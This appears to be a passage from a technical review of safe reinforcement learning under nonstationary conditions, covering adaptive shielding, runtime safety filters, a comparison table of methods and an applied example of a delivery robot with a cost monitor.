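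In training, gravity, mass, friction and two other parameters varied between 0.3 and 1.7. In testing, they ranged from 0.15 to 0.3 or from 1.7 to 2.5, and there were more obstacles. The full method, which also trains the policy to avoid actions with high long-term costs, achieved high reward and low cost rates on all the main tasks. It had to infer the parameters, whose true values were given to the competing algorithms. Episodes took 5% to 45% longer to compute. All the tests were in simulation.

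In *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, Tomashevskiy (2026) makes such a filter stricter or looser depending on the remaining budget and the traffic density. In four driving simulations, the average collision rate fell from 8.2% to 0.7%, but the comparison was with a policy that had no filter.

| Method | Is the policy safe while it adapts? | Must the new task resemble training? |
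|---|---|---|
| Constrained meta-reinforcement learning | Yes, with high probability | Yes, it must come from the same distribution |
| Safe in-context learning | Usually in tests, without a guarantee | Same kind of task, but layouts can differ |
| Adaptive shielding | Only the long-run cost rate has a bound, if predictions stay reliable | The learned functions must fit the new dynamics, but parameters can lie outside the training range |

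For the delivery robot in December, blending is the safest choice if training included mixes as crowded as December's. If it didn't, restricting crowded trips is safer than relying on any of the three methods. The betting monitor can keep running while a policy adapts, because its false-alarm limit holds as long as each trip's expected cost, given everything that has happened so far, is within budget. So the company can let the policy adapt and switch back to the cautious policy when the monitor raises an alarm.
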